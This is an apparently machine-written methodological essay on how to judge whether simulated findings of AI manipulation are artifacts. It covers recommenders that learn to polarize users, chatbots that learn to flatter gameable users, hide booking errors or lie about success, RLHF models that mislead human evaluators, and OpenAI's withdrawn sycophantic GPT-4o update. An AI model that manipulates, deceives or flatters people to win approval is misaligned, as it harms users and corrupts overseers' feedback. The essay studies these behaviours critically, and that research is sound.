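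The separation is useful but incomplete, because a list of recommendations doesn't depend on the user's response to it but may depend on users' responses to earlier lists. This is why replacing the response model changed the amount of coordinated content that users saw. Li and colleagues acknowledge that exposure after user feedback also depends on the model. In a manipulation experiment, the equivalent of the first measure would be how often the policy shows opposing items, and the equivalent of the second would be how far users' preferences move. Readers can check the first against the recommendations, but the second is only as reliable as the rule that updates those preferences.

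Readers also need to be able to find the results that don't fit the overall finding. A report should give the verdict, effect size and number of runs for every cell. It should state whether the researcher retrained the policy for each cell or reused one trained elsewhere, and which assumptions stayed the same across all cells. If some runs failed or became unstable, the report should mark those cells as unresolved instead of counting them as null results.

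An adequate report of the running example would be: "We assumed that five opposing items raise a susceptible user's click probability from 0.4 to 0.6. We calculated the total undiscounted clicks from investing once and from serving throughout, in 54 combinations of fading rate, number of steps, susceptible share and cue. With a perfect free cue, investing produced more clicks than serving throughout at 30 and 100 steps if the increase faded by no more than 10% per step. Without a cue, the same was true when all users were susceptible. When 20% were susceptible, investing produced more clicks only at 100 steps with no fading. We did not train a policy or test other update rules."

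## Judging whether a positive or null result is an artifact

A sweep shows how widely a finding holds across the user models tested, but the finding may still depend on something that all of those models share and real people lack. A positive or null result is an *artifact* if it comes from a modeling choice with no counterpart in real users, and so disappears under other, equally defensible choices.

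### The objection that the designer wrote the answer in

Critics of a positive finding can argue as follows:

1. The researcher designed the simulated users so that certain outputs change them, or win their approval, in a way that increases reward.
2. Training increases reward, so it finds those outputs.
3. The result therefore restates the researcher's assumption and gives no information about real users.

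The first premise is often true, sometimes almost word for word. In the therapy setting of Williams and colleagues, a language model predicted each user's rating from written instructions. For conversations about overspending, the researchers told it that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend" and that other users would like the chatbot to tell them not to. In the booking setting, the rating instructions said that the user doesn't like errors, and the chatbot's instructions said that "if you don't mention the error, the user will not know". The researchers therefore rewarded the chatbot for hiding the error and told it that hiding the error would work.

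The second premise is weaker, because training can miss an incentive that exists. But the critic is right that when a researcher can solve the user model exactly, as in the running example, training adds nothing to what the calculation already shows about the incentive.

The conclusion follows if the claim is about real users, because training on simulated users, however extensive, provides no evidence that the simulation's assumptions about people are correct. For weaker claims, researchers have three replies.

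One reply is that ordinary training produces the harmful behavior without any instruction to do so. The therapy chatbot's instructions were to help its patient and keep its replies to a moderate length. They didn't mention encouraging bad habits, so that behavior came from the ratings. This supports the claim that this training method can produce harmful behavior. The reply is weaker for the booking chatbot, because its instructions hinted at the harmful behavior.

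Williams and colleagues started with a safety-trained model, and it still learned to manipulate simulated users. Adding more safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. This supports a stronger claim, that training can produce manipulation even with a common safeguard in place. It also removes one reason to doubt that the finding applies to real users, since commercial chatbots have safety training too. But it doesn't establish that real users would reward the same replies.

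The third reply is that the researchers specified the reward but not the strategy. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the booking data, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, though nothing in its instructions suggested this. Kasirzadeh and Evans's update rule likewise doesn't specify that a recommender should identify users and then polarize them. This reply gives some support to the claim that the finding holds across a range of conditions, because manipulation still appeared when developers blocked one strategy. The support is limited because only the training conditions varied, not the users. The reply hardly applies to the therapy chatbot, whose users were instructed to reward the encouragement it learned to give.

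### Simulations as experiments

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, argue that researchers should judge recommender simulations by the standards of experiments. They contrast a model that had to be realistic with one that did not. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay to test a proposed dam. The engineers wanted to draw conclusions about the real Bay, so they calibrated the model's pumps with measurements from it. The model predicted that the dam would not improve the water supply and would cause ecological disaster. Tight control matters more than realism in Schelling's model of neighborhood segregation, which resembles no real city but shows that a single preference about one's neighbors is enough to separate two groups.

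A model like Schelling's is enough to show that manipulation is possible, but a claim about real users needs one like the Bay model. The objection that a result is an artifact is strongest when researchers build the first kind of model but draw conclusions that require the second.

Winecoff and colleagues find that simulation research on recommender systems often falls short even when judged as experimental work. They compare four simulation studies of filter bubbles. Two attribute increasingly uniform consumption to feedback loops in the recommender. The other two attribute it to users' own preferences, and suggest that recommendations only change the speed of the process or even prevent it. Only the second pair gives users biased preferences, which could explain the conflict, but the studies also measured uniformity differently. For example, one compared the items consumed by pairs of similar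 users, while another measured the distance between one user's successive choices. When the latter study added a comparison between users, it too found that recommendations made them more alike.

Winecoff and colleagues also tried to reproduce two published simulations, which took months of trial and error even though both were described in detail. One, by Chaney and colleagues, compared recommenders with an ideal one that knows users' true preferences. The simulation paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how many items the two had in common. Winecoff and colleagues at first matched users by their true preferences, whereas the original study had matched them by the recommender's current estimate of those preferences, a difference of one line of code among hundreds. When users were matched by the estimate, every recommender made them more alike than the ideal one did,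 but when they were matched by true preferences, two common types of recommender made them less alike than the ideal one did. These results were averages over 400 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The position paper recommends that simulation researchers agree on a few core measures and report them even when a study introduces a new one. It also calls for standard implementations of common components and for open, well-documented code. It draws on only a handful of cases, so it doesn't establish how often conclusions reverse in this way. Its recommendations would help researchers find out why two simulations disagree, but further checks would be needed to show whether either simulation's users behave like people.

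### Five checks on a positive result

The following checks are in rough order of cost.

To test a positive result, a researcher can first cut the link from the policy's actions to the user's later preferences and train again. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulator, this means setting the polarization factor to 1, so that opposing items no longer strengthen partisanship. If the new policy still shows left-wing users a long run of right-wing items, the gain from polarizing them can't be the reason, and the finding fails. The link must be cut before training, because manipulative behavior learned with the link in place can carry over after it is cut. A conversation with a single reply has no later preferences, so the researcher should instead cut the link between the harmful reply and the user's approval. For example, the booking users could see the error message. If the chatbot still learned to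 claim success, it would have done so for some other reason, perhaps because of its instructions.

The next check is to flatten any region of preferences that makes users easier to satisfy, so that users can still change but the change no longer earns extra reward. Carroll and colleagues deliberately gave their circle such regions by making users choose more consistently in some directions than in others. A researcher could rerun the experiment with equal consistency everywhere. If the recommender still gathered users in the same place, the uneven consistency would not explain the original result. If the gathering stopped, the uneven consistency would explain it, but the finding would then depend on a feature that the researchers built in. That would count against a range claim until someone showed that real users have a similar feature.

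The next check is to vary the size of the effect and look for a graded response. The table shows this check for a strong left-wing user in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulator, with the polarization factor varied. It assumes a policy that knows the user's position, 30 steps, and no discounting.

| Polarization factor | Best number of right-wing items to show first | Expected clicks | Gain over showing only left-wing items |
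|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 12.00 | 0 |
| 1.02 | 0 | 12.00 | 0 |
| 1.04 | 9 | 12.86 | 0.86 |
| 1.06 | 11 | 15.35 | 3.35 |
| 1.08 | 8 | 17.09 | 5.09 |

The incentive begins at a factor of about 1.026 and then grows steadily. The number of right-wing items shown does not, because a user who responds strongly reaches the cap on click probability sooner. A researcher should therefore look for the gradient in the reward gained, not in the number of right-wing items. If trained policies polarized users at 1.02, that would count against the finding, because it would suggest that something other than the incentive was responsible. Polarization at 1.04 but not at 1.08 would also count against it, because it would suggest that training was unstable. The equivalent test for a chatbot is to vary how much better a gameable user rates encouragement than honest advice.

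The fourth check is to replace the user model with one built by another team. That team should work from a description of the service and the evidence about its users, without knowing what the first team found. If the result disappears under the new model and the evidence favors neither model, the result may be an artifact and certainly doesn't support a range claim. Changing only the language model that simulates the user is a weaker test. Williams and colleagues used one language model for ratings in three settings and another in the advice setting, where the first was not realistic enough, but they wrote the instructions for both.

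Finally, researchers can compare the simulated users with people, without training a manipulative system on the public. They can train a policy on simulated feedback, then show volunteers outputs from the trained policy and the reference policy in a low-stakes task. The finding doesn't apply to people if the volunteers don't change, or if they don't reward the outputs that the simulated users rewarded. The size of the response matters as well as its direction. If a policy gives up reward now to change users and get more reward later, a response that is too small can leave it with less reward overall.

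### What a null result can hide

A null result needs the same scrutiny, especially if a developer plans to release a system because of it. The table lists five ways an experiment can hide an incentive.

| Possible cause of the null result | Test | Sign that the null result was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Weak optimizer | Start training from a hand-written manipulative policy | Training keeps the policy, which earns more than honest service |
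| Short episodes | Train again with longer interactions | Manipulation appears as length increases |
| Missing cues | Give the policy each user's type | The policy treats susceptible users differently |
| Averaged measure | Report each group and the direction of its shift | Shifts in different groups cancel out or disappear in the average |
| Fixed preferences | Let preferences or judgements change | The policy learns to change them |

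The test for a weak optimizer works well in the running example. A learner that starts by serving users will probably never find the five-item plan, but one that starts with the plan earns 15.5 clicks. Dropping any one of the five items lowers that total to 10.8, so small adjustments won't lead the learner away from the plan. If training keeps a manipulative policy that it could not find on its own, the original null result reflects a failure of exploration.

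Large shifts can cancel out in an average even when they aren't confined to a small minority of users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender made left-wing users more attached to the left and right-wing users more attached to the right. On a single left-right scale, with equal numbers on each side, the average shift would be close to zero.

If a chatbot has no cues about its users, a null result may be correct for the system as tested, because the chatbot may have no reason to treat any of them differently. But the result no longer applies once the developer adds a memory of past conversations. If the simulated users' preferences are fixed, no policy can change them, so the null result is true by construction. It isn't evidence about users whose preferences can change, and it doesn't rule out a policy that wins undeserved approval from users whose preferences stay the same.

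### People who judged a trained model's answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues carried out something close to the fifth check in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, though in practice the reward usually comes from a cheaper stand-in for human judgement. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answer, and another to write short programs.

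For the passages, the stand-in was a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human judgements. They tried one trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from a public website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they first watched people check code and found that they wrote only two or three simple tests, so the stand-in rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Its rewards had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

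The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students ten minutes for each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specialized reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
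| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Wen and colleagues also rewarded a model for being correct instead of for seeming correct. When that model was wrong, it misled people far less often.

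The study tests whether a model that learns to win undeserved approval from a stand-in will also win it from people. It doesn't test the rest of the user model. Nobody's preferences changed, and the trained model had no information about individual evaluators, so it couldn't target any of them. Williams and colleagues nevertheless took the study as support for their own. They argued that paid evaluators are harder to exploit than users, which would make the human results a conservative estimate.

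Micah Carroll, one of those researchers, later challenged the evidence with Chandna and Fluri in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the study's training code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound correct. In their reproduction, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

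They then repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward, whereas in the original study it had stayed close to 50%. The newer model or the new prompt must account for part of the difference, although in their summary they attribute the earlier failure entirely to the missing text. When they cut the passages again as a control but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, yet it still did not fall as the reward rose.

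*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many developers cut long texts to save computation, and that the team withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check it. This reasonably describes some human evaluators, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention these choices.

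Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study, so their criticism doesn't undo the finding that people accepted more wrong answers. Given their criticism, the original study shows that training can make a model more misleading to people when honest work can't earn the reward, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF does so. The dispute also suggests checking whether an honest policy could have earned a high reward in a simulation. In Williams and colleagues' booking setting, it probably could not, because the booking tool always fails and users dislike errors.

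### A chatbot that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

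This case tests the assumption that real users' approval can push a deployed chatbot towards validating them, which Wen and colleagues' experiment could not test. It also illustrates how null results arise. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. Most offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve the release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off, but the company released the new version because the measurements were positive.

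OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it withdrew all the changes at once, so the episode isn't enough to tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI says memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that memory does so broadly. OpenAI also doesn't report whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently, or whether anyone's preferences or judgement changed.

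### Field experiments on recommenders

The experiments on recommenders mainly test the update rule, by measuring whether recommendations change what people think. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, on a custom-built copy of YouTube's interface. In three, people chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, one version of the recommender offered three more from the same side and one from the other, and another version offered two from each. In the fourth, people watched sequences that either became more extreme or stayed constant.

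The recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. This result counts against user models in which a few recommendations cause a large shift in political opinion. Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. They also didn't train the recommender to maximize engagement over time, so the experiment doesn't test whether a system would learn to change people.

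Small effects may also go undetected. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the research, notes practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) detected a small effect of feed order on attitudes. For ten days, researchers reordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X (formerly Twitter) to show more or fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by two points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't show that the shift lasts or makes people click more.

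A small shift can still create an incentive if it lasts and raises later clicks. Suppose the five opposing items in the running example raised the later click probability by only 0.02, from 0.40 to 0.42. Showing them would lose clicks over 30 steps, but if the shift were permanent, it would gain clicks in any interaction longer than 80 steps. Nobody has established how a point on an attitude scale translates into clicks, so the experiment can't settle whether showing such items to real users would gain more clicks than it loses.

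How long a shift lasts therefore matters as much as its size. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Nature Asia reports that the experiment had 4,965 participants and that the effects persisted after people returned to a chronological feed.

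This helps explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found little change in political attitudes. If people had already changed, removing the cause might not change them back. The same is true in the running example when the shift is permanent. Once a user has shifted, they click on preferred items with probability 0.6 whether or not the manipulative policy continues, so switching it off would show no effect. Switching the policy off tests whether the shift is reversible, so a null result leaves open whether the policy caused it.

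Gauthier and colleagues' experiment supports the assumption that a real feed can produce lasting change, but it doesn't show that the change in opinion caused the rise in engagement. The feed might increase engagement by showing more interesting posts and shift opinions as a by-product, in which case there would be no manipulation incentive.

### Verdict on a recommender finding

Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a recommender learns to polarize its users. They didn't retrain it with the effect on preferences removed (a factor of 1), but the calculation above shows that opposing items would then have no value to a well-trained policy. There is no separate region to flatten, because in their model a more partisan user is by definition one who clicks more. The response to effect size is graded, at least for the best possible policy, and the threshold of about 1.026 lies within the range of 1.01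 to 1.10 that they used.

The finding fails the fourth check because the polarizing phase disappears under attraction. Field studies of backfire in people don't make up for this, because their results conflict and none of them measures a rise in clicks after each item.

The possibility claim holds because the polarizing phase is a consequence of the backfire rule rather than an accident of training. A range claim would have to be limited to user models in which backfire is strong and lasting enough to make up for the lost clicks. As a prediction about real news readers, the result is best treated as an artifact of the rule until someone measures a backfire effect of the required size.

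### Verdict on a chatbot finding

The therapy chatbot that targeted a gameable 2% of users passes the first check more convincingly, because the experiment included a control. The chatbot generally gave honest advice to users who rewarded honesty, and when the researchers changed only the character traits in a profile, the chatbot's behavior changed. It also passes the second check, since the users who disliked encouragement were the ones who didn't reward harmful replies.

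Williams and colleagues did not test a graded response, because their rating instructions described only users who wanted encouragement and users who wanted the opposite. They varied the chatbot model, the cues and the share of susceptible users, but nobody outside the team built a second set of users. Their results strongly support the claim that manipulation can arise, but they support claims about the range of conditions in which it arises only for users who follow the same rating instructions.

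OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o makes it likely that training on user approval can make a chatbot too validating in general, so that part of the finding is probably not an artifact. Neither that episode nor Wen and colleagues' experiment tested whether a chatbot would learn to target a small minority of real users. In the simulation, targeting did not depend on profiles that described users as gullible, since a favorite color or the conversation itself was enough. But half the users in those tests were gameable, and each type of user always followed the same rating instructions. It is still unknown whether a small minority of real users would give cues and ratings consistent enough for a chatbot to learn from.
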